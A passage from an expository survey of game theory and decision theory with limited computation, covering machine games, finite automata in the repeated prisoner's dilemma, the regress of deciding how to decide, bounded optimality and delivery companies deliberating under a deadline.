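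The two theorems are compatible, and which one to use depends on what a player who breaks an agreement can compute. If every player faces the same limits, Halpern and colleagues have the better case, though players who negotiate through encrypted moves can be criticized as artificial, just as machines that recite business cards can.

### Games with no equilibrium at all

Limiting players to polynomial time can also remove every equilibrium. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, neither has a best choice, because there is always a larger number. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, built games in which running time replaces the number.

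Their games use one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Each player receives a list of outputs and tries to find inputs that produce them. A player who solves more of these puzzles than the opponent gets a higher payoff. The game of size n has about log n puzzles, and trying every possible input takes about n steps for the first, n² for the second, n³ for the third and so on. When n is about a million, there are 20 puzzles, and the first takes about a million attempts and the second about a trillion.

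In large games, any polynomial-time program can expect to solve only a limited number of puzzles, however long the list becomes, and another polynomial-time program with a longer running time can solve more. So whatever programs the two players choose, at least one would do better to switch. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, there is no equilibrium, even an approximate one. Players with unlimited time would have an obvious equilibrium in which both solve every puzzle. Halpern and colleagues compare the competition between time-limited players to an arms race and see something similar in Bitcoin, whose miners keep buying more powerful machines to solve cryptographic puzzles.

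The problem can arise even if both players have the same fixed time limit, as in a second example where each may take at most T steps. They first play matching pennies, in which each chooses 0 or 1, and one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. They then use their remaining steps to print as many characters as they can, and whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1.

Matching pennies on its own has an equilibrium only if both players choose at random, but generating a random bit takes at least one step. A player who randomises could do at least as well at matching pennies by using a program with a fixed choice built in, and would then have time to print another character. If neither player randomises, the one who loses at matching pennies would do better by making the other choice. So no pair of programs is an equilibrium.

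Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when players have finitely many strategies and can choose among them at random without using any resources. Neyman's players can do this, since they pick a machine at random before the game and randomising does not count towards the machine's size. If a random choice uses some of a player's limited time, the theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium, even with finitely many programs.

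## The case for charging players for their computation

Under a limit on machine size, a player allowed 1,000 states has no reason to use only ten, even if the other 990 don't raise her payoff. Some theorists therefore set no limit and instead subtract an amount from a player's payoff for the computation she uses, as Good's type II agent does when deciding alone. In a game, this deduction also affects the other players, because a machine that uses less computation may be easier to exploit.

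### A small fee for every state

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied two players who repeat the game forever, each using a finite automaton. In every round, the model charges each player for every state in her machine, including states the machine never enters. The charge is so small that she will accept any number of extra states for a higher average payoff, so the number of states matters only when two machines earn the same average.

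Even this fee rules out tit for tat. When two tit-for-tat machines meet, both cooperate in every round and neither enters its defecting state. Either player can delete that state, leaving a one-state machine that always cooperates, and still average 3 per round. But then her opponent can earn 5 per round by always defecting. The same reasoning rules out the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

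A threat survives only if the states that carry it out have some other use. Rubinstein compared this with institutions and human abilities, which tend to decay if nobody uses them regularly. For example, suppose the players take turns defecting. In her defecting state, each player defects until the other cooperates. She then cooperates for one round, whatever the other does, and returns to her defecting state. Each player gets 5 and −5 in turn, for an average of 0. A player who refuses to cooperate when her turn comes faces defection forever and averages −3. Neither player can drop a state without lowering her average, because a one-state machine averages −1 if it always cooperates and −3 if it always defects.

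Rubinstein also required each player's machine to remain her best choice throughout the game. Under this condition, the players either defect in every round or settle into a cycle in which exactly one of them defects in each round, so lasting mutual cooperation is impossible. Perfect optimisers could sustain cooperation in this endless game, so Rubinstein's fee has the opposite effect to Neyman's limit on machine size, which made cooperation possible in a game where perfect optimisers would always defect.

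### How many equilibria the fee removes

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, required only that each machine be the best choice at the start of the game. Players can then cooperate again, provided they first carry out their punishments. Suppose each machine starts by defecting and switches to cooperating once the other has defected. If the other defects later, the machine goes back to defecting. Two such machines defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. A player who deleted the defecting state would cooperate in the first round, and the other machine would keep defecting against her. This pair fails Rubinstein's stricter condition because both players would delete the defecting state right after the first round.

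Rubinstein and Abreu proved that in symmetric games with two actions per player, the average payoffs in every equilibrium lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can combine rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, or rounds in which only the first player defects with rounds in which only the second does. They cannot mix the two patterns, so the unequal agreement from Neyman's theorem, with averages of 4 and −1, is no longer an equilibrium.

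*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) summarises the argument. The best reply to a machine with m states never needs more than m states, so in equilibrium both machines are the same size. Once play settles into a cycle, neither machine uses a state twice before the cycle ends. If one player makes the same move in two successive rounds while the other changes his, she could use one state for both rounds and leave it when his move changes. She could then play the same way with one state fewer, so her machine was not the best one. In equilibrium the players must therefore change their moves in the same rounds, which keeps them on one diagonal of the payoff matrix.

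Rubinstein and Abreu called the effect a "striking discontinuity" because a fee too small to measure removes a large share of the equilibria. But the result depends on using the fee only to break ties. Hernández and Solan set a definite fee for each state and let players pick their machines at random. As the fee approaches zero, the players can again come close to any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than the other can hold her to by repeating one action.

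In these equilibria, some of a machine's states serve two purposes, and the opponent does not know which purpose a state is serving at a given moment. A player with a large enough machine could find out and take advantage, but the extra states would lower her payoff by more than she gained. If the number of states matters only for choosing between machines with equal payoffs, she will use as many states as she needs to find out, and the original pair of machines is no longer an equilibrium.

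### Machine games

Halpern and Pass replaced the automata with Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Their machine games work as follows.

1. Each player chooses a machine from a given set. As in Rubinstein's model, the choice itself is free.
2. Chance gives each player some private information, called her type, which her machine takes as input. The machine may also toss coins.
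3. Each machine produces an action. A complexity function measures the machine's run on that input, as in their theory of single decisions.
4. Each player's utility depends on everyone's types, actions and complexities.

Player i's utility is u_i(t, a, c), where t, a and c list all the players' types, actions and complexities. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, except that players choose machines instead of actions.

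The complexity function applies to each input separately, so a program can have low complexity on easy problems and high complexity on hard ones. Utility depends on everyone's complexity, so the model also covers races. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for example, a contestant has to weigh thinking longer against pressing the buzzer before her opponents do.

In the game about prime numbers, where a right answer earns $2 and declining earns $1, a player should test the number only if the test costs her less than $1. Halpern and Pass consider a version with odd numbers of about 100 binary digits, in which any program that runs for two or more units of time has 2 deducted from its payoff. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, and every primality test takes more than two.

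A player who tests the number earns 2 for a correct answer but loses 2 for the computation, which leaves her with 0, while a player who declines gets 1. Answering "composite" every time would average about −27, because about 3% of odd numbers this size are prime and each mistake carries a penalty of 1,000. Her best program therefore declines every number. On any particular number, though, a program that always prints "prime" or one that always prints "composite" would earn 2. In ordinary game theory, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each type that can occur, but this no longer holds in machine games, because acting differently for different types may take computation.

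### Why rock–paper–scissors has no equilibrium

In the usual equilibrium of rock–paper–scissors, both players randomise. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from the payoff of a player who randomises and nothing from that of a player with a fixed move. The game then has no equilibrium, and the same is true for any positive charge.

Suppose first that a player randomises. As in matching pennies, some fixed move would do at least as well before the charge. For example, if her opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, then paper earns her 0.30 on average, rock −0.10 and scissors −0.20. If he plays each a third of the time, all three earn 0. In both cases she does better by playing the best fixed move and avoiding the charge, so no player randomises in equilibrium.

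That leaves pairs of fixed moves, and in each of these at least one player would do better by switching, so no pair of machines is an equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors may have no equilibrium even if players can toss coins for free up to a point. A player can toss a coin twice and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads, trying again after two tails. No fixed number of tosses gives probabilities of exactly one third, so she may in principle have to go on forever. If only the first 10,000 steps are free, exact randomisation is not entirely free, and the earlier argument applies again.

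In practice the failure hardly matters. A player who tosses up to 10,000 times, and plays rock if every toss is tails, gives her opponent an advantage of about 10^−3010 per game. Halpern and Pass point out that such approximate equilibria can still guide players. But a charge of 1 for any randomising gives players a much larger incentive to stop.

They also use the charge to explain why people randomise badly. They cite a 2001 study by Mark Walker and John Wooders, who found that professional tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often. Suppose a receiver gains 1 by guessing the direction correctly and loses 1 by guessing wrongly. If his best predictions are right 51% of the time, he gains 2 on average over 100 serves. If trying to predict breaks his concentration and loses him more than that, he does better not to try, and the server has no reason to randomise more carefully.

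The same idea underlies pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. Tennis is a weaker case, because switching too often is a simple pattern that a receiver might exploit without much effort.

### Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

Halpern and Pass proved that a machine game has a Nash equilibrium if it meets these conditions:

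- players choose from a finite set of machines that do not randomise, or pick one of them at random;
- picking a machine at random costs nothing beyond the cost of running it;
- there are finitely many types;
- a computer can calculate the game's probabilities and utilities to any desired accuracy.

Most of the proof follows from Nash's theorem, since the machines can be treated as the actions of an ordinary finite game. But the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, and a Turing machine can randomize only by tossing coins. Halpern and Pass showed that some equilibrium has probabilities that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. The Turing machine then tosses coins to generate a random number, one binary digit at a time, until it has enough digits to determine which machine to run.

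Whether free randomisation is realistic depends on the setting. A computer program can produce random bits far more easily than a person playing rock–paper–scissors. Some game theorists interpret a player's randomised strategy as a description of what the other players expect, while the player makes a fixed choice. Under this interpretation, players don't randomise, so there is no randomisation to charge them for.

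A player charged for computation may strictly prefer a randomised program to every fixed one, even when randomness itself carries a charge. Halpern and Pass note that the fastest tests for prime numbers use random choices and have a tiny chance of error. The preference can arise if only these tests finish before a time penalty applies. In ordinary games, a player never strictly prefers to randomise, because one of the fixed choices always does at least as well.

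### When a full report costs too much

People who design auctions and voting rules often rely on the revelation principle. Suppose players send messages to a trusted mediator, who recommends actions, and their strategies form an equilibrium. The principle guarantees that another mediator could get the same result by asking the players for all their private information, with truth-telling as an equilibrium. A designer looking for the best rule therefore needs to consider only rules under which everyone reports everything truthfully.

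The principle can fail if sending or preparing a report reduces a player's utility. Halpern and Pass give an example in which two players each receive a long binary string. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places. A player gets 1 if she correctly guesses which is the case and has sent fewer than k + 2 digits, and 0 otherwise.

With strings of 1,000 digits and k equal to 9, each player sends her first ten digits to the mediator, who tells both whether the digits match. Different strings agree in at most nine places, so they always differ somewhere in the first ten digits. Both players earn 1, and neither can do better. A designer who considered only full reports would miss this rule, because a player who truthfully reported all 1,000 digits would exceed the limit of ten and always get 0.

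### How a small charge for memory supports tit for tat

Halpern and Pass use a charge for memory to explain cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their machines receive the other player's last move as input at the start of each round, so a machine can play tit for tat without remembering anything. A machine that uses memory loses at least α. The game lasts N rounds, and a payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m, where the discount factor δ is below 1. They show that it is an equilibrium for both players to play tit for tat if α is at least 2δ^N, δ is greater than 0.5 and N is greater than 2.

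If a player facing tit for tat first defects in some round k before the last, she gains 2δ^k in that round but loses at least 6δ^(k+1) in the next, when her opponent retaliates. The loss is larger than the gain whenever δ exceeds one third, and nothing she does afterwards can make up for it. With δ equal to 0.9, for instance, she gains 2 in the round she defects and loses at least 5.4 in the next, discounted to the same round.

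A player who defects only in the last round gains 2δ^N, but to do this reliably she has to count the rounds, which takes memory and lowers her payoff by at least α. If α is at least 2δ^N, counting is not worthwhile.

She could also try to defect in the last round by luck, using a machine that has no memory but randomises. Such a machine cannot distinguish the last round from the one before, since in both its only input is that the opponent has just cooperated. (This is why N must exceed 2. In a two-round game, the machine has no previous move as input in round 1, so it can tell the rounds apart.) It is therefore at least as likely to defect for the first time in an earlier round as in the last. If it first defects in the last round with probability p, its expected gain is at most

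p[2δ^N − (6δ^N − 2δ^(N−1))] = pδ^(N−1)(2 − 4δ),

which is negative when δ is greater than 0.5. So no machine, with or without memory, does better than tit for tat.

The charge for memory can be very small in a long game. With δ equal to 0.9, it must be at least 0.24 for a game of 20 rounds and 0.01 for a game of 50. Any positive charge makes tit for tat an equilibrium if the game is long enough, largely because discounting makes a gain in the distant last round nearly worthless. Without discounting, defecting in the last round gains 2 however long the game is, so the charge must be at least 2.

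Halpern and Pass find this explanation more natural than Neyman's, in which players may have to recite long random sequences to keep their machines busy. But their result depends on which machines are free. Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation carry the same charge here, so a player has no reason to give up her ability to punish. If the charge for unconditional cooperation were even slightly lower, perhaps because it never has to read the opponent's last move, she would switch to it, and her opponent could then defect throughout. This happens in Rubinstein's model. Halpern and Pass therefore allow extra charges for computation only if machines as simple as tit for tat remain free.

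Simulations suggest that what players are charged for also matters when they evolve. *Finite Automata Play Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Information Processing Costs* describes a population of automata that competed in the finitely repeated game, with the more successful ones surviving. The automata defected often at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when they were penalized for their size, but not when they were penalized for how often they changed state. Two automata can cooperate in every round without changing state, so they can avoid the second penalty.

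### Whether the right costs can explain anything

A theorist who may choose the charges can make almost any behaviour an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass raise this objection themselves. They say that in any ordinary game, any strategies that a computer can carry out become an equilibrium if every other strategy carries a large enough charge. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, a charge of 3 for any program except "always cooperate" makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a player would then earn 2 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, the payoffs would be −6 for defecting and −5 for cooperating. This would "explain" why people cooperate, but a similar charge could equally well explain why they defect.

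Their first reply is that people do keep strategies they know to be imperfect, because changing takes effort. If a player could gain at most 0.01 by switching and switching costs her 0.02, she will keep her current strategy. They find this especially plausible when a designer publishes a recommended program and anyone who wants a different one has to write it. The reply shows that some switching costs exist, but it does not limit the costs a theorist may assume.

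Halpern and Pass also distinguish the framework from particular assumptions about costs. The framework alone rules out very little, but adding an assumption about costs can yield predictions. For example, if memory has a cost and simple reactions do not, players will cooperate less when they can see how many rounds remain. This distinction is the better reply to the objection that the framework rules out too little, provided the theorist fixes the cost before looking at the behaviour and uses the same cost in other games. Halpern and Pass leave measuring such costs by experiment to future work.

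The framework can also be used for purposes other than explaining behaviour. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, apply it to cryptographic protocols that replace a trusted mediator. Game theorists usually ask whether a protocol preserves equilibria, that is, whether players who would be willing to give the mediator their true information and follow its advice would be equally willing to run the protocol. Cryptographers ask whether a cheater could do more harm, or learn more, through the protocol than through the mediator.

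Halpern and Pass proved that, under mild assumptions about utilities, requiring the game theorists' condition to hold in every game, including games with costly computation, makes it equivalent to a version of the cryptographers' condition. The computation costs are needed to capture privacy. Suppose a protocol leaks something about one player's information that saves another player some computation. In a game where that saving harms the first player, she would use the mediator but refuse to run the protocol. The freedom to choose any costs is an advantage here, because a secure protocol should work whatever the players' costs are.

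### Choosing to forget

A player may want to change her plan halfway through a computation. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) therefore treats each step of a machine as a move in a larger game. Sequential equilibrium refines Nash equilibrium by also requiring that a player's strategy still be best at later points in the game, given what she believes there.

In an ordinary game, the rules determine what a player knows each time she moves. In a machine game, what she knows depends on the state of her machine, so by choosing a machine she partly chooses what she will know. If using memory lowers her utility, she may rationally pick a machine that forgets. The tit-for-tat player doesn't keep track of the round number because knowing it would add less to her utility than the memory required would subtract.

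Because of forgetting and global costs, it matters when a player evaluates her plan. Suppose her input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a simple program earns her 6 on either. She could add a routine that earns 10 on input 0, but the extra states would lower her payoff by 3 on both inputs. Before she sees the input, the routine is not worth adding, because it would lower her average payoff to 5. Once she sees a 0, she would prefer to have it, because it would earn her 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 6. The simple program is therefore a sequential equilibrium if she commits herself at the start, but not if she can reconsider during play.

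Halpern and Pass proved that the two standards agree if changing what a machine does after one input does not change the charges for other inputs. Running time meets this condition. If the player lost the 3 only when she used the routine, she would average 6.5 with it and would want it both before and after seeing the input. The number of states generally does not meet the condition, but Halpern and Pass suggest treating a machine's states as its hardware. A player cannot get new hardware during a computation, so she can only consider other programs for the states she already has, and the two standards agree again.

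## Who pays for deciding how to decide?

A player whose payoff is reduced by the computing she does still has to choose what to compute, and choosing well takes computation too. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Working out the best amount takes effort, so she also has to choose a method, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast. Comparing methods takes effort as well, so she needs a way to choose among them, then a way to choose that, with no obvious end. Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as one more act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression" (quoted in Conlisk 1996, *Why Bounded Rationality?*).

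Each view of limited computation stops the series of decisions about how to decide by leaving some of the effort uncounted. Simon's satisficer puts effort into examining options but starts with an aspiration level that took her no effort to set. Thorstad objects that people often deliberate about what standard to set, where to look first and when to lower it. An agent who uses the value of computation looks only a fixed distance ahead, often one step, and does not count the time this takes.

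Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they do not penalize players for finding the best machine. They think this suits players who have learned, from experience or theory, how every machine behaves on every relevant input. A modeller can add a penalty for searching for a new strategy, but the players then know its size without computing it.

### Lipman's complete set of options

If an agent is too limited to find the best action, it seems inconsistent to assume that she finds the best way to look for it. Lipman (1991) tried to answer this objection in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. In his example, one action pays $100, and the other pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. Lipman built the agent's options in levels. Level 0 contains the two actions. Level 1 adds ways to find out what the second action pays, such as using a calculator. She may not know whether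 the calculator can handle 500 digits, so level 2 adds ways to find that out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman asked whether this process ever produces a complete set, meaning one that already contains every way the agent could reduce her uncertainty about the options in it.

The finite levels are generally not enough. The agent could plan to run a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on for as long as she likes. This plan draws on every level, so it belongs to none of them. Lipman put such plans in a further level, after all the finite ones, and kept adding levels. He proved that this process eventually reaches a complete set if there is some limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty one computation can address. The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and each plan has a maximum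 number of steps. A chess player with a clock roughly meets these conditions.

These levels are only the modeller's way of describing the agent's situation, so she does not have to think through them all. Lipman argues that once the description is complete, she must choose the option she thinks best, because nothing is left that could explain a different choice. A theorist can therefore assume without contradiction that a limited agent uses the "optimal" procedure.

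But the procedure is optimal only given the agent's own perceptions. If she feels sure that the number is prime and that checking is pointless, she takes the $100, and in the model this is optimal even if the number is composite. Lipman takes such perceptions as given and concedes that his proof does not show how to derive them from the facts of the problem. They may even depend on how the problem is written down. He imagines a player with 45,000 strategies, one of which is always worse than another. She will probably notice this if the worse one is in row 1 and the better one in row 2, but perhaps not if the better one is in row 20,000. Lipman's proof answers the charge of inconsistency, but we can't use it to work out how long a player should think or to predict how long she will.

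### Stopping after one step

Conlisk wrote P for the original problem, F(P) for the problem of how much effort to put into P, F²(P) for how much effort to put into F(P), and so on. He doubted that this series would often converge, or that its limit would describe a problem anyone faces. He advised economists to study P and F(P) and, at least initially, ignore the rest.

In his version of F(P), an agent who spends effort T reaches a decision X(T). With no effort she uses a rule of thumb, and more effort moves her towards the perfect decision, though with some randomness. If Π is her payoff and each unit of effort costs C, she chooses T to maximise

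E[Π(X(T))] − CT.

Suppose a firm would earn 100 with a rule-of-thumb price and 200 with the perfect one. Each hour of analysis costs 10 and halves the remaining gap on average. The firm does best to spend three hours, which leaves it with 157.5, but it can't work this out without knowing how quickly analysis closes the gap. If finding that out takes two more hours, it ends up with 137.5. If it instead guessed any whole number of hours from one to six, it would end up with at least 138.4. A firm that might otherwise spend 20 hours on analysis, and so lose nearly everything it earned, has more reason to plan first.

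Conlisk concedes that F(P) does not escape the regress. An agent who cannot solve P may well be unable to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. His best defence is that someone who meets many similar problems may arrive at the right amount of effort by trial and error. For this to happen, the problems must stay difficult, the right amount must be the same for each, and the agent must find it. He considers these conditions delicate and says a modeller may have to defend the assumption as a practical compromise.

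Thorstad reaches a similar stopping point by a different argument. He thinks that each further level takes much more effort and soon brings little benefit, so limits like Lipman's have little to do with the problems people face. He proposes judging each level separately. A hotel booking is rational if no other booking would have been better, and a way of choosing hotels is rational if no other way would have been better once effort is counted. Someone can therefore use the best method and still make an irrational booking. The levels don't have to be solved together, and people face only those at which they can make a choice, probably the first few. At a very high level, it may be rational not to deliberate at all.

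Judging the levels separately explains how a good method can lead to a bad choice. But it does not make any of the choices easier, and an agent who cannot find the best method still has no advice to follow.

### Leaving the choice to a designer

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, apply the standard to the agent's whole program. They argue that designers control only the program, which produces all of the agent's actions and computations. A standard for single actions or computations may therefore require something that no program can do.

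Let M be a machine, L_M the finite set of programs it can run, and E the environment. V(l, M, E) is the utility that results from running program l on M in E. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l in L_M.

The formula has no separate penalty for computing. A slow program scores badly because the world changes, or the clock runs down, while it is working. Suppose a machine can run only three chess programs. One moves at once and wins 40% of its games, and another thinks for ten seconds on every move and wins 55%. The third spends two seconds per move deciding how long to think and wins 58%. The third program is bounded-optimal, although it will sometimes think for too long or play a bad move. Its win rate already reflects the effect of those two seconds, so we don't have to assess them separately.

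A single wasted instruction can keep a program from being boundedly optimal, so Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is a fixed number k such that, on all sufficiently large problems, its worst-case performance on a machine k times as fast is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine.

For example, suppose a program has to sort n letters before a truck leaves, and the best program takes n log₂ n steps. A program that takes three times as many steps meets the weaker standard, because a machine three times as fast makes up the difference for any number of letters. A program that takes n² steps doesn't meet it, because the speedup it needs grows with the number of letters, from about 100 times for 1,000 letters to about 50,000 times for a million.

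Russell and Subramanian also construct programs that meet the weaker standard under any time pressure. A program can handle an unknown deadline by running for one second, then restarting with two seconds, then four, and so on, while keeping its last finished answer. Once it has an answer, the run that produced it always took more than a quarter of the time used so far. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for the time lost to restarts.

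Someone still has to find the best program. One must exist, because the set of programs is finite, but a machine with one kilobyte of program memory allows about 10^2466 programs. Russell and Subramanian found an efficient method for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with automated mail sorting, and they begin to discuss how a system might learn the best configuration from experience. For more complicated machines, the designer has to decide how long to search and where, so she faces the regress herself. But she only has to search once for a program that will make many decisions. If she spends 1,000 hours on a program that saves six minutes per decision, she recovers that time after 10,000 decisions. Natural selection or competition can also improve programs without anyone planning the search, but neither is guaranteed to produce the best one.

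### Judging an agent by its record

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that it is generally hard to design a bounded-optimal agent. They instead ask how an agent should learn from an endless series of decisions. In each round she chooses an option, estimates her reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. She also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The set might contain every program that runs within a certain time. The agent is rational if she meets two conditions:

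- Her estimates are not too high on average in the long run. If e_t is her estimate and r_t her reward in round t, the average of e_t − r_t must not stay above zero.
- She has evidence against any hypothesis she keeps rejecting. If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate in infinitely many rounds, she must test it by following its recommendations. Its record, the sum of reward minus promise over the tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which she rejects it.

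Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a sure payment or bet on a remote binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, and she cannot predict the digits better than chance. The sure payment is 0.3 in half of the rounds and 0.6 in the others. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly its value. Following it always earns the promised amount, so from some round on her estimates must be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Betting earns 0.5 on average when she tests this hypothesis, so her estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. Repeating the argument with promises ever closer to 0.5 pushes her estimates up to at least 0.5 in the rounds with the low payment and 0.6 in the others. Since her estimates must not exceed her earnings on average, she has to earn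 an average of 0.55, and she can do this only by almost always betting when the payment is 0.3 and taking it when it is 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so those that bid too much run out of money. Small allowances give every hypothesis further chances, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so it does not inflate the agent's estimates in the long run.

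The auction takes computing time. An agent who considers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit, which may grow from round to round, generally has to exceed that limit herself, but only by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Choosing among methods therefore generally takes more computation than the methods do, though the excess can be small. The theory does not subtract this computation from her rewards.

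Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward, she will earn at least that much on average in the long run. This holds even in problems where no agent can both know the value of each option and always choose the better one. For example, suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or choose a second option that is worth 1 if she takes the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If she knows that she will take the 0.5, the second option looks better, but if she switches, it is worth nothing. An agent who learns from her record ends up taking the 0.5 almost every time.

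Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about the current round. If we rescale the payoffs used earlier to lie between 0 and 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.8 and mutual defection 0.2. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 would earn 1 whenever the other player cooperated. But if the agent happens to test it only in rounds when the other player also defects, each test earns 0.2 and worsens the hypothesis's record. Both players can then go on cooperating in nearly every round.

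The theorem proves only that such pairs of agents exist. Other pairs defect nearly all the time, so the theory allows cooperation between limited players but doesn't predict it. In general, play can come arbitrarily close to any combination of joint actions that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself with a single fixed action. If a player's hypotheses include the simplest programs, her long-run average utility is at least what she could guarantee herself in this way.

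The theory also provides no guidance for a single choice. An agent could choose badly in the first million rounds and still meet both conditions, and someone who gets one chance to bet on one digit of π has no record to learn from. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation, and think no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem. A bounded-optimal program would use its time well from the first decision, but somebody would have to find that program first.

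### Measuring the effort of planning about planning

Researchers could compare these stopping points by giving the same tasks to agents that plan their thinking to different degrees and measuring the total time each agent uses. In the pricing example, the firm should spend two hours planning its analysis only if guessing would leave it with less than 137.5 on average. Whether planning is worthwhile depends on how bad the firm's guesses are and how long the planning takes, both of which can be measured.

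The Go and chess experiments described earlier did not separately measure the time spent deciding what to compute. Hay and colleagues gave both versions of their Go program the same number of simulations, so their result leaves out any extra time the new version needed to choose which simulations to run. Lichess records only the total time per move, so Russek and colleagues could not separate the time a player spends analysing a position from the time spent deciding whether to continue.

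Psychologists have studied how people monitor their own reasoning. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad cites experiments in which people took longer over problems with a tempting wrong answer than over versions without one, and felt less sure of their answers. They seem to notice that they might be wrong even when they don't correct the mistake. He also describes an increasingly popular view that people control their thinking mainly by responding to such feelings, without analysing their own methods.

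If that view is right, one level of control above ordinary reasoning may take very little effort, which would support Conlisk's advice to stop there. But slower answers and lower confidence do not show how much effort the monitoring takes, or whether another level would help. A stronger test would be to train people to plan their thinking and then see whether they did better in the same total time, including planning. If the training helped only on problems like those they practised, that would be a reason to prepare good methods in advance, as a designer does. If it also helped on unfamiliar problems, Conlisk's reason for ignoring F²(P) would be weaker.

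## Should limited computation go to one's own problem or the joint one?

An agent must choose what to compute as well as how long to compute. If several agents could gain by solving their problems together, each can spend its limited computing time on its own problem or on the joint one. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, analysed this choice as a game in which computing steps are moves.

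### Two delivery companies

In Larson and Sandholm's example, two delivery companies each have their own vehicles and parcels. Each company wants to make all its deliveries with as little driving as possible, and finding the best routes is NP-complete. If the companies pooled their vehicles and parcels, they might drive less in total, because one company may already pass close to some of the other's customers, but planning the pooled routes is also NP-complete.

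The companies use anytime algorithms, which give a usable solution whenever they stop and a better one if they run longer. A performance profile describes how the value of an algorithm's solution grows with computing time. The profiles below are invented examples for companies with four hours before a deadline.

| Hours of computing | Proposer's own problem | Receiver's own problem | Joint problem |
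|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **2** | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| **3** | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| **4** | 10 | 8 | 20 |

The game works as follows.

1. Until the deadline, each company computes in private. It can spend each hour on its own problem, the other company's problem or the joint one. Computing is free, but the time is limited.
2. At the deadline, one company, the proposer, offers the other a payment for pooling. The receiver can only accept or refuse.
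3. If the receiver accepts, the companies use the proposer's joint solution. The receiver gets the payment and the proposer keeps the rest of the value. If the receiver refuses, each company uses the solution it has found to its own problem. The value of that solution is its fallback value.

Larson and Sandholm proved that if both companies know from the start which of them will make the offer, the receiver should compute only on its own problem. The receiver ends up with the offer or its fallback, whichever is larger. Its computing cannot change the offer, because the proposer doesn't see what it has computed. Finding a good joint solution doesn't help it either, because any agreement uses the proposer's joint solution. It can improve only its fallback, and a higher fallback never leaves it worse off. Working on its own problem is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as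 good as any other strategy whatever the proposer does.

The proposer can work this out and expects the receiver to have a fallback of 8, so 8 is the lowest offer the receiver will accept. If the proposer spends all four hours on the joint problem, it can offer 8 and keep 12. If it spends them on its own problem, it gets 10. It therefore works on the joint problem. In general, when both companies know the performance profiles and the deadline, the proposer should work on the joint problem exactly when

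joint value − receiver's fallback > proposer's own fallback.

If four hours of work on the joint problem produced only 17, the proposer would keep 9 after paying the receiver. It could get 10 instead by working on its own problem and making an offer the receiver will refuse. Dividing the time never helps, because the proposer will use only one of its two solutions. For example, with three hours on the joint problem and one on its own, it would keep 19 − 8 = 11 instead of 12.

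In effect, the proposer pools when the joint value exceeds the sum of the two fallbacks, which is 18 here. So given what the receiver does, the proposer's selfish choice also produces the larger total. The waste is in the receiver's four hours, which produce routes that nobody drives and serve only to secure a payment of 8.

In an example outside Larson and Sandholm's model, a team that controlled both computers could put both to work on the joint problem and might find routes worth 24, which is 4 more than selfish computing yields. The companies could divide the 24 into 14 and 10, which is better for both than 12 and 8. But a receiver that had spent its time on the joint problem would reach the deadline with a fallback of 0, and the proposer could then offer it almost nothing. The receiver should help only if the proposer commits beforehand to paying it more than 8. How much a second computer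 would add also depends on how well the companies can divide the work.

### Computing on the other company's problem

The proposer may not know how good a solution the receiver will find. Larson and Sandholm represent this uncertainty by turning the performance profile into a tree. Each branch is a possible result of the next computing step, with a probability estimated from earlier runs of the algorithm.

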